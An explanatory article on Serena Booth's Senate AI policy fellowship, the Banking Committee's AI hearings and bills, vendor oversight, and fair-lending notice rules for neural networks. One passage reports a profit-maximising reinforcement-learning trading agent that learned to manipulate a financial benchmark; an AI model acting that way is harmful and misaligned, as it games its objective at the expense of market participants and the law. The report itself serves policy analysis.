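# Serena Booth's AI policy work as a US Senate science policy fellow

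## The fellowship and the Senate committee where Booth worked

Serena Booth is a computer scientist at Brown University who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States Senate from September 2023 until about the start of 2025. Booth held a Science and Technology Policy Fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. These fellowships place scientists in the federal government, usually for a year. Booth worked with the Democratic staff of the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Banking Committee).

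Booth came to the Senate straight from a doctorate at MIT and had been an associate product manager at Google before graduate school, according to a short MIT profile, *Serena Booth*. Booth studies specifications, the means by which people tell an AI system what it should do, such as a reward function (the score that a system learns to maximise), preferences between outputs, or corrections. In an interview with Brown's computer science department, Booth described a finding from graduate school that experts make systematic errors when they design reward functions. Booth was already interested in government during the doctorate, and Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, written at that time, describes a visit to Congress with a student group, the MIT Science Policy Initiative.

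Booth's day-to-day work in the Senate is hard to establish, because staff draft bills and letters that only senators sign. A materials scientist who held a similar fellowship wrote for IEEE-USA, the American arm of an engineers' association, that the public knows little about these behind-the-scenes roles, "somewhat purposefully". No document found so far credits Booth with a particular bill, letter or hearing, so the committee's record can't be treated as Booth's.

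### What the committee does

The Senate sends each new bill to the committee that handles its subject. The committee can call witnesses to a hearing, rewrite the bill in a session known as a markup, and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. It can also take no action, and most bills end this way. Committees also question the heads of federal agencies and vote on the president's nominees to lead them. The Banking Committee covers banks, securities markets, consumer credit, mortgages and housing, monetary policy, public transport, and export controls.

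The abstract of Booth's 2025 conference talk, *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, lists agencies with meaningful AI rules. They include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders; the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive business practices; and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment markets. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department office, is on the list because it licenses exports of sensitive technology. The Banking Committee oversees all of these agencies except the Federal Trade Commission, which answers mainly to the Senate's Commerce Committee.

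In the first part of the talk, Booth distinguished between Congress, which legislates, and agencies, which regulate. Export controls on AI chips are a good example. In 2018 Congress passed a law letting the Commerce Department require licences for exports that bear on national security. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security used that power to set technical thresholds above which chips needed a licence to be shipped to China, without a vote by senators on the thresholds. A committee that dislikes such a rule can summon the head of the agency, write letters, or try to change the underlying law, but it cannot rewrite the rule.

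For forty years, under a doctrine known as Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, while Booth was at the committee. Agencies that want to apply an old statute to a new technology are now in a weaker legal position, and more depends on the exact words Congress chose. Booth's abstract includes this change in what researchers should understand about AI regulation.

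Each party on a committee hires its own staff. Majority staff work for the chair, who decides which hearings take place and which bills come to a vote. Minority staff work for the ranking member, the senior member of the other party, and spend more of their time on questions for witnesses, amendments, letters and bills that may have to wait for a change of control. Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that the majority also hires most of the staff. Irwin described technical knowledge of AI as passing from committee staff, who prepare briefings, to aides in each member's office, who adapt them to that member's priorities. In principle, a technical adviser on a committee can therefore reach more legislators than one in a senator's office.

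The best guide to a fellow's work comes from Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher formerly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who joined the Senate in the same group as Booth and advised Senator Mark Kelly. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) lists analysing proposed AI bills, developing ideas for new ones, finding partners in both parties, meeting companies, agencies and constituents, and training the office's staff to use AI. Booth's work may well have been similar, except that a committee has no constituents to meet. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff also describes helping to research, draft and build support for the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a bill for a national campaign on AI literacy that Kelly and the Republican Mike Rounds introduced in July 2024. Booth has not publicly claimed a similar role in a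 bill.

### How AAAS assembled the AI cohort

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer senators were writing AI bills with very few people available who had built an AI system. AAAS had been sending scientists to Washington for fifty years, but it took in one class of fellows each September and seldom tied a fellowship to a single subject.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive and longtime AAAS member, pushed for an exception. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported that Mundie raised the idea with the AAAS chief executive, Sudip Parikh, over dinner in July 2023. He argued mainly that if AAAS waited for its next class, no specialists would reach Congress through the programme until September 2024, and by then the first debates on AI legislation might be over. Parikh agreed, and AAAS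 took two months to launch what it called the "Rapid Response Cohort in AI".

More than 130 people applied for six places. Applicants had about two weeks to apply and, if chosen, two more to move. Wagstaff's chronology starts on 31 July, followed by the panel interview on 15 August, the offer on 18 August and the flight to Washington on 30 August.

AAAS sent one fellow each to Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and a sixth, Booth, to the Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds were obvious choices, since both belonged to the small group leading the Senate's work on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. AI also fell within the Banking Committee's work, because lenders were already using automated systems to judge borrowers, subject to laws the committee had written and agencies it oversaw.

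Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so offices compete for scientists as well as the reverse. AAAS has continued to offer the AI places. Wood (2025), reporting for the University of Texas at San Antonio, wrote that more than 230 candidates competed for the class that began in September 2025, which again had six places.

### Booth's dates and the change of majority

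Booth stayed longer than originally planned. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump dated 5 September 2023, describes the fellowships as year-long and the six fellows as already at work, though Bordelon puts their arrival in October. Wagstaff left after the year, but Booth was still employed by the Senate on 8 November 2024, according to Brown CS's announcement that Booth would become an assistant professor in autumn 2025.

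Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, dates the fellowship from 2023 to 2025. It had ended by 4 March 2025, when Booth gave a talk at Berkeley that Bay Area Science advertised as *Musings on AI Policy from a Former U.S. Senate Staffer* (2025). By then Booth held another fellowship, at Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. These dates place the departure in roughly the first two months of 2025. Brown CS and the Berkman Klein Center both use the AAAS title for the later period too, so Booth probably remained a fellow throughout and did not move to the committee's own payroll.

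Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, chaired the Banking Committee throughout 2023 and 2024 but lost re-election in November 2024. When the new Congress met on 3 January 2025, Republicans took the majority, Tim Scott of South Carolina became chair, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts became the committee's senior Democrat. Booth therefore spent almost all of her time on the majority staff under Brown. Her time on the minority staff under Warren lasted two months at most, and perhaps only days.

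As the majority party, the Democrats controlled the committee's agenda, but they could not pass laws on their own. Republicans held the House in those two years, and most bills need sixty of the hundred votes to get through the Senate. Wagstaff's review of that Congress listed measures including AI pilot projects, research programmes and a prize competition, but found no action to regulate AI.

### The dispute over who pays

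In December 2023, a few months after Booth's cohort arrived in the Senate, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay the fellows' salaries. AAAS said the five companies supplied roughly 35 percent of the cohort's funding and the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individual donors. One of the nonprofits, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, gave $150,000. Horizon also ran separate congressional AI fellowships with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

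Those Horizon fellows had caused a controversy of their own that autumn, over whether it was wise for nonprofits to cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Fortune (2023) explained that the practice was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

Critics saw a clear conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff who worked on the Banking Committee, which happened to be Booth's committee. Others feared that Congress might lose interest in rules against biased, discriminatory or inaccurate AI. Mundie's part in the project added to the suspicion, because Mundie was still advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI at the time and had personally asked friends at the companies to contribute.

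AAAS answered that no company influenced who became a fellow or which office the fellow joined. The companies said the same, and Mundie described the project as a personal initiative that none of them had discussed beforehand. Senator Brown's spokesperson told Bordelon that the senator had long benefited from fellows with varied expertise and would "always stand up to industry and special interests".

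AAAS's answer addresses the crudest worry, that a company could pick its own fellow. It does not fully address the other worry, because donors who cannot choose a fellow can still choose a subject, and these donors chose to fund AI advice while Congress was deciding whether to regulate them. AAAS itself treated the arrangement as unusual. None of the five companies gave money that year to AAAS's main fellowship programme, which relies mostly on the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits.

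Very little of this evidence concerns Booth. Bordelon's article did not name Booth or report any case of a company steering a fellow's work. It did say that two of the six had previously worked at big technology firms, and Booth, a former Google employee, was presumably one of them. Stretton's comparison also fits the Banking Committee only loosely, since the committee does not oversee AI companies as it oversees banks. Its remit still overlaps with the industry, because it covers rules that Nvidia's exports depend on, and because banks rent computing power and AI models from technology companies.

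On that last point, Booth later took a position that the donors had little reason to want. The 2025 abstract argues that the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage market, needs the power to examine and regulate the outside technology companies that serve the institutions it supervises. Much of the rest is about discrimination and consumer protection, the subjects that critics expected industry money to push aside. This opinion was published after the fellowship began to wind down and is not a record of advice given inside the committee. Still, it is the closest thing to direct evidence about Booth, and it suggests that capture did not occur.

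### Proposals for Congress to employ its own experts

Even people who defend the fellowships tend to call them a stopgap. An aide to Senator Wyden praised past AAAS fellows to Bordelon, but added that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for them. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, objected that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. Booth's stay of around a year and a half fits that pattern. The pattern also appears at TechCongress, a separate programme that places technologists in congressional offices and no longer takes corporate money. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), the programme has placed 130 fellows since it began, of whom 30 went on to full-time jobs in Congress and five more were about to. The programme's founder told Bordelon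 that two-thirds would like to stay.

Congress used to have its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995, after Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House. The office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders and was overseen by a board of 12 legislators, with the two parties equally represented, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). Moran called for Congress to rebuild the office in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (September 2026), arguing that lawmakers now have few trustworthy sources on technology besides the industry. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, told Transformer that a successor would need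 closer to $100 million.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has a science and technology team that is a partial replacement. It was set up in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar called it "better than nothing". Neither that team nor a revived Office of Technology Assessment would do quite what Booth did, because both are designed to write assessments that either party can use, whereas a committee fellow works for one party's senators, on their bills and questions. A bigger budget for committee staff, which Transformer also lists as a proposal, would be a closer substitute. Kosar noted that Congress could vote itself the money at any time, but voters tend to think it has too many staff already.

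Individual members have begun to act without waiting for that. In October 2026 Irwin reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow to work only on AI, apparently the first AI-only post in any House member's personal office.

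## The AI questions before the Banking Committee in 2023 and 2024

Booth's biographies don't list any bills, but Wagstaff has described how one came about. Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, took it to Senator Kelly for feedback and priorities, and then developed the ideas with a team. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act. House members introduced a companion bill in September 2024, after what Wagstaff describes as productive conversations with that chamber. In May 2025, senators combined the bill with another on AI education and reintroduced it.

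That bill fell under the Commerce Committee, so it doesn't indicate what Booth was working on. The Banking Committee's hearings and the bills the Senate referred to it show which AI questions it faced in 2023 and 2024.

### The first hearing on AI in finance

The committee took up AI at about the time Booth arrived. On 12 September 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified at an oversight hearing. Headlines gathered in LLRX's *AI in Banking and Finance, September 15, 2023* (2023) focused on his warnings about financial stability and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of real people). On 20 September the committee held a hearing that the law firm Orrick, in *Senate Banking Committee debates AI in finance* (2023), called its first on AI in financial services.

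The Senate Banking Committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025), lists three witnesses. Melissa Koide runs FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology and data in finance. Daniel Gorfine had been the first chief innovation officer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, studies AI in financial markets. Senator Rounds sat in for Tim Scott as the senior Republican.

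Brown and Rounds both said that existing law already applied to AI, and Rounds accepted that lending algorithms "cannot simply exist in a black box". But Brown wanted Congress to require rigorous testing of AI models before companies use them, while Rounds wanted regulators to wait for Congress to act. Rounds also complained that an SEC proposal on predictive data analytics would damage uses of the technology that already worked well.

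The witnesses disagreed mainly about when to regulate. Gorfine argued that finance already had a sound regulatory framework, and that governments should wait for specific risks to emerge and then write narrow rules for them. He argued that broad rules do most harm to small firms and community banks, which can't afford to work out whether a new product will comply. Wellman replied that acting before a risk materialises "is sometimes essential to avoiding really terrible outcomes". Gorfine then conceded that data privacy already needed a national framework and that stronger controls on high-frequency trading had been justified more than a decade earlier. By the end, they disagreed mostly about how much evidence of a risk is enough to justify acting early.

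Wellman's research was the best argument for acting early. His group had built a trading program that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries many actions and learns which ones work best. Its only goal was profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a price that determines the value of something else. Such a program can place orders that push the benchmark up, lose a little on those orders, and make more on a contract whose value follows the benchmark. Much of the law on market manipulation depends on intent, and in this case no person intended to manipulate the benchmark. Gorfine thought a firm that wilfully failed to build in controls would look reckless, but he hadn't checked whether recklessness would satisfy the law.

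Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Wellman to suppose everyone agreed that an AI system predicted repayment better than current methods. He asked whether the government should be able to reject the system because it disliked who got the loans. Wellman answered that the most accurate system is not necessarily the best one, and that fairness is also a legitimate interest. Kennedy took this as a call for quotas, which Wellman denied. Koide's evidence suggests that the conflict between accuracy and fairness may be less severe than Kennedy assumed. When FinRegLab tested machine-learning models for lending, automated methods produced alternative models with smaller gaps between demographic groups than traditional methods did. The tests did not cover generative AI, which Koide said FinRegLab had not yet seen lenders use for credit decisions.

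### Fraud, financial stability and two competing bills

Fraud came up repeatedly. Senator Robert Menendez cited consumer reports of nearly $9 billion in losses in 2022, more than a quarter of it from scammers posing as someone else. Brown said he had recently written to several banks and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about deepfakes that fool voice-authentication systems. Those letters probably predate Booth's arrival.

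At another hearing that November, the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, told the committee that opaque AI could magnify a market disruption and "turn tremors into earthquakes", according to Law360's *CFPB's Chopra Warns AI Could Spark Flash Crash, Bank Runs* (2023). He suggested that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of federal financial regulators that watches for threats to the financial system, might need to act.

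Less than three weeks later, Kennedy and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat also on the committee, introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), known as the FAIRR Act. It would have given FSOC 180 days to report on AI threats to financial stability and on gaps in the regulators' existing rules. It would also have required exercises in which regulators and companies rehearse an AI-driven market disruption.

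The bill's liability section addressed the problem Wellman had described. It would treat anyone who deployed an AI model as having whatever state of mind securities law requires for an offence, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A trading firm could no longer escape liability by pointing out that nobody had told its program to manipulate prices. The exception is important because written compliance procedures could count as reasonable steps.

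In the press release *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond to AI* (2023), Sen. Mark Warner's office said the bill would triple penalties when someone uses AI to break SEC rules. But the bill's text covers only violations that involve "machine-manipulated media", a category aimed at deepfakes, and allows penalties of up to three times the normal amount. The bill-tracking site LegiScan lists a committee hearing on the bill on 18 January 2024 (*US SB3554*) and another on 8 February as the last action (*Bill Texts*). The committee never sent the bill to the full Senate.

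Rounds took nearly the opposite approach in August 2024 with the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act. The bill would have created regulatory sandboxes where financial firms could try out AI products that don't fit neatly within existing law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *U.S. Senator Rounds Introduces Legislation Aimed at Fostering AI Innovation* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended. Rounds reintroduced it in July 2025 with the Republican Thom Tillis and the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Andy Kim, and the Senate sent the new version, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), to the Banking Committee. The new bill's opening lines describe "AI Innovation Labs" where firms can experiment "without expectation of enforcement actions". French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a bipartisan companion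 bill, according to the committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*.

The sponsors had their own staff, and Rounds's included an AAAS fellow, so a bill's referral to the Banking Committee is no reason to credit Booth with it.

### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Schumer's group ran a separate process for the whole Senate. In autumn 2023 it held nine closed sessions, the AI Insight Forums, where more than 150 experts spoke to senators and staff. The first took place a week before the Banking Committee's September hearing. Warner told the hearing that all 22 participants in that forum had raised their hands when asked whether AI needed guardrails. This did not much reassure him, since many of them came from the companies behind social media, an industry on which he said Congress's legislative record was "a big fat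 zero".

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the roadmap that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released that May, covers both finance and housing, although none of the nine forums that preceded it was devoted to either. The group supported a review of gaps in financial regulation. It encouraged committees to write legislation ensuring that financial companies use accurate and representative data in their AI models, and that regulators have the tools to enforce the law. It was vaguer on housing, encouraging committees to investigate AI's risks and opportunities with a focus on transparency and accountability, while "recognizing the utility of existing laws". It also wanted committees to explore ways to deter AI-enabled fraud, particularly against elderly people and veterans.

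The committee was free to ignore these suggestions. The working group also asked, in general terms, that regulators be able to get the information they need to enforce existing law. This request bears on a gap Booth later singled out, because when a bank or mortgage company rents its AI from a supplier, the supplier has much of that information.

### Third-party vendor authority

Booth wants the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to have third-party vendor authority, which is power over outside suppliers. By her count, five of the seven federal financial regulators have this authority. FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill* (2026) reported that the other agency without it is the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA).

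If a bank rents an AI model to help with loan decisions, its regulator can examine the technology firm's work as though the bank had done it on its own premises, according to the Government Accountability Office. Examiners can question the firm that built the model directly instead of relying on what it told the bank. If a credit union rents the same model, the National Credit Union Administration can check how the credit union manages its supplier but can't examine the supplier. This limit is significant because credit unions seldom have the resources to build AI themselves and already use outside models for loan decisions, risk management and customer support.

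Booth describes the FHFA as overseeing mortgages, which is a simplification. The agency regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and bundle them into securities, and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other financial institutions. It doesn't regulate the companies that lend to homebuyers. Many of those companies are nonbanks, which take no deposits and are supervised mainly by the states. By 2024 nonbanks handled the payments on 66 percent of the loans, by value, in federally backed mortgage securities, up from 27 percent ten years earlier, according to GAO's *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026).

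Suppose a nonbank mortgage company rents an AI model from a technology firm to decide which applicants to approve. It sells the loans to Fannie Mae and keeps collecting the borrowers' payments, which is known as servicing. State examiners can inspect the mortgage company. The CFPB can check that it follows consumer law and, under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, can examine its suppliers for the same purpose. The FHFA can examine Fannie Mae, including how carefully Fannie Mae vets the companies it deals with.

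The FHFA can also review the mortgage company itself, but only indirectly. It has controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008 under an arrangement called conservatorship, and the GAO found that since 2021 the agency has used that position to carry out on-site reviews of several nonbanks. It would lose this ability if the conservatorships ended. The FHFA has no statutory power to examine the technology firm.

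The FAIRR Act would have let the FHFA regulate any permissible activity that Fannie Mae "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise". Servicing loans on Fannie Mae's behalf seems to fit that wording, so the agency could probably examine the mortgage company's servicing directly. The technology firm would probably remain outside the FHFA's authority, because the mortgage company rented the firm's AI model for its own lending decisions, before Fannie Mae had bought any loans. If Fannie Mae rented the same model to assess the loans it buys, the firm would clearly be covered. The power Booth recommends would close a gap in the FHFA's oversight of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it would not give the agency authority over every mortgage lender's AI.

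The idea is also older than Booth's fellowship. In 2021 the FHFA's director, Mark Calabria, asked Congress for a "limited and tailored" power to examine third-party service providers, citing the growing role of nonbanks (ABA Banking Journal, *FHFA Calls on Congress for Authority to Examine Third-Party Service Providers*, 2021). A House committee approved a bill covering both agencies in May 2022 (MeriTalk, *House Panel Approves Financial Sector Cyber Bill*, 2022), but the full House never voted on it. Its sponsor, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, introduced it again in January 2024, and LegiScan lists no action after its referral to committee (*US HB7036*). Booth's recommendation matches part of the FAIRR Act, which was before the committee during her fellowship, but anyone following the subject could have arrived at it.

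### Objections and the position in late 2026

Most of the organised opposition has come from credit unions. Stverak (2026) states it most fully in *DCUC Letter to Rep. Foster Third Party Authority*, written for the Defense Credit Union Council, whose members serve military families. Foster had presented his latest bill as a response to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Stverak objected that the text is not limited to AI or cybersecurity and treats a company holding sensitive customer data the same as a routine, low-risk supplier. That criticism is fair and applies equally to the FAIRR Act, whose relevant section has "artificial intelligence" in its heading but covers services of every kind.

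Stverak also expected credit unions to bear the cost, because they fund the NCUA. She warned that extra examinations could drive small technology suppliers out of the market and leave credit unions dependent on a few large ones. The letter includes no estimate of either effect. Stverak instead suggested that bank regulators share what they learn from examining suppliers. This would avoid duplicate inspections of large firms that also serve banks, but would not cover suppliers that sell only to credit unions.

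Another argument in the letter is weaker. Stverak noted that federal agencies reported 32,211 information-security incidents in the 2023 fiscal year despite their extensive powers, and concluded that more authority does not necessarily bring more security. That's true, but the figure doesn't indicate how many incidents there would have been with less oversight.

The NCUA has changed its position. Todd Harper, then its chairman, called the missing power a "regulatory blind spot" in a statement from the NCUA (2022). By May 2025 the agency had a new chairman, who told the GAO that the power might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions. The GAO, which first recommended granting the power in 2015, kept its recommendation.

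Official support has been more consistent for the FHFA's half than for the NCUA's. In December 2024, FSOC called on Congress to give the relevant agencies adequate powers over outside suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Oversight Council Argues for More Control Over FinTech*. A year later, under a new administration, it urged Congress to give the FHFA such powers. The summaries of that recommendation in Orrick (2025) and PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* do not mention the NCUA. The FHFA's plan for 2026 and 2027 states that the agency lacks statutory authority over third-party providers, according to American Banker's *FHFA plan renews its effort to grow counterparty oversight*. The same article observed that the current director, Bill Pulte, has sought more control over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac than some predecessors, which could make some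 legislators reluctant to add to the director's powers.

Two pending bills would close the gap. Warner and Kennedy reintroduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), or FAIRR Act, on 6 August 2026, and the Senate again referred it to the Banking Committee. According to PRIA's bill summary, *FAIRR Act*, the new version keeps the powers for both agencies and also requires the SEC to write rules on testing and human oversight of AI. The summary lists no votes. Foster introduced the *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026* in the House on 2 September, and FastDemocracy's page of the same name lists no action since the bill's referral to committee that day. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Both also combine the FHFA's power with the NCUA's. Stverak's letter does not mention the FHFA,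 so a bill for the FHFA alone might well meet less resistance.

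## Booth's account of how existing US law governs AI

In a two-page abstract for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Booth called it "a common misconception" that AI escapes meaningful regulation. Most American statutes are technology-agnostic, meaning they regulate an activity, such as lending, whatever tool people use for it. A bank that replaces a loan officer with a neural network still has to obey lending law. The abstract only outlines a talk, so it develops one example of existing law applying to AI and names most of Booth's proposed reforms without defending them.

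People with very different politics hold similar views. Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2024), from a left-leaning think tank, called for a presidential memorandum directing agencies to review how they could use their existing powers against known AI risks. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Existing laws already fight AI housing discrimination* shares much the same premise but concludes that states should stop writing new AI bills. Booth thinks the old laws matter a great deal but need repair. Skadden's *Reconciling AI With Fair Lending and Consumer Protection* (2024), from a law firm that advises lenders, is less favorable, noting that credit laws of the 1960s and 1970s are not always the best fit for AI.

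### From loan refusal to adverse action notice

Booth's main example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate. According to the legislative history in the U.S. Code, the original act covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. It also added the provision Booth relies on, which requires lenders to give reasons for turning people down.

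A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses the loan, or won't lend on roughly the terms requested, the applicant is entitled to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. The lender can send the reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to ask for them, in which case the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. Booth also counts a worse interest rate as an adverse action, which is right unless the applicant accepts the worse offer. Regulation B, the detailed rules under the act, does not require a notice in that case.

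The reasons must be specific. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Suppose a lender awards points for three things and requires a total of 430. An applicant scores 390:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Below maximum | Average of applicants who narrowly passed | Below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 250 | 70 | 190 | 10 |
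| Debt | 90 | 200 | 110 | 125 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 120 | 150 | 30 | 118 | 0 |

Debt has the largest shortfall in both columns, so it is the first reason on the notice. The simplest calculation measures each shortfall from the maximum. But the official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods that measure it from an average, either of applicants who narrowly passed or of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. Here, the maximum-based method also suggests length of history as a third reason, even though this applicant did slightly better on it than people who got the loan.

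The notice can be very short. The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons and lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence," without explaining how or why it counted.

A points model is easy to explain because the score is a sum, and anyone can see what each factor added. A deep neural network combines its inputs through many layers of calculation, so the effect of debt can depend on everything else in the file. For example, a network might learn to subtract 60 points when an applicant has both high debt and a short credit history, but nothing for either alone. If the lender takes the file of a refused applicant who has both, lowers the debt and runs the model again, the 60 points come back, and debt looks like the reason. Lengthening the credit history instead has the same effect. But if the lender starts with an applicant who has neither problem and adds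 high debt, the score does not change, and debt looks irrelevant.

One popular technique uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, and would assign 30 points to each factor. All of these calculations describe the model correctly, but they give different answers to the question the notice has to answer. A real network may have hundreds of inputs that interact in this way.

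### Whether the act rules out deep learning

Booth concludes that the act "effectively precludes" decision support systems based on deep learning, but the act itself requires specific reasons and does not ban any type of model. The CFPB likewise said in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence.

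Booth's best support is a footnote in that circular. Some lenders use a second, simpler method to explain a network's decisions afterwards. The CFPB warned that such explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. As the 60-point example shows, checking is hard partly because there may be no correct ranking to check against when methods disagree about which factor mattered most.

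The day before the Banking Committee's first hearing on AI in finance, the CFPB released a stricter circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), under which lenders could not just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If it cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods. Few lenders could confidently extract such precise reasons from a network trained on large amounts of behavioural data.

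A network could still need explaining even if it only advises an employee who makes the final decision. According to the commentary, if a scoring system neither approves nor rejects an application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons given for the refusal must come from both stages. This supports Booth's use of the term "decision support".

Some of the evidence against Booth's claim comes from the CFPB. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) quotes the agency as saying that law-abiding companies "have long used advanced computational methods" and have been able to explain their decisions. That phrase covers much more than neural networks, so it doesn't show how many lenders use them. But a lender can design a neural network to be easier to explain, for example by limiting which inputs may interact or by ensuring that more debt never raises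 a score. The act seems to deter lenders from using unrestricted deep networks to refuse credit, but "effectively precludes" is too strong for deep learning as a whole.

The deterrent has probably weakened since Booth wrote. In May 2025, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents. The agency said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The circulars explained how the CFPB read the law and had never bound lenders. The National Consumer Law Center advises consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). The duty to give specific reasons remains in the statute. The agency's summary of its 2026 changes to Regulation B, CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no change to adverse action notices.

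### Credit reports and financial data

Booth names two more laws as guardrails. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to anyone who uses a consumer report, such as a credit file, to make a decision, including lenders, employers, landlords and insurers. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who turns a person down because of a report must identify the company that supplied it and disclose any credit score used. The person then has 60 days to ask for more details, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, and can dispute mistakes.

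This law helps people find bad data, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act helps them learn why a lender turned them down. A lender cannot comply with that act just by listing the factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, because the score may not have been the reason for the refusal.

The law is difficult to apply to AI because much of the data AI uses may not count as a consumer report. Late in Booth's fellowship, the CFPB tried to extend the law's practical reach by issuing a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and proposing a rule on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. It withdrew the circular, along with other documents, in May 2025, and RegReport's *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states’ enforcement of CFPA* (2025) reported that it dropped the proposed rule the same month.

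The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to protect customers' information and to tell them how they share it. Customers can refuse some kinds of sharing with outside companies. But the act makes an exception for the institution's service providers, as long as the institution tells customers about the sharing and the contract keeps the data confidential. A bank can therefore send customer records to an AI supplier without letting customers refuse. The act also doesn't cover a chatbot company that collects similar information directly from users and isn't a financial institution.

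### The retreat from disparate impact

Booth wants to update disparate impact law to deal better with algorithmic bias, but the abstract doesn't say how. Under this law, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose a lender's model doesn't take race as an input but approves 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants. The gap alone doesn't make the model unlawful. The lender can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. A challenger can still win by showing that another model would serve that need about as well with a smaller gap.

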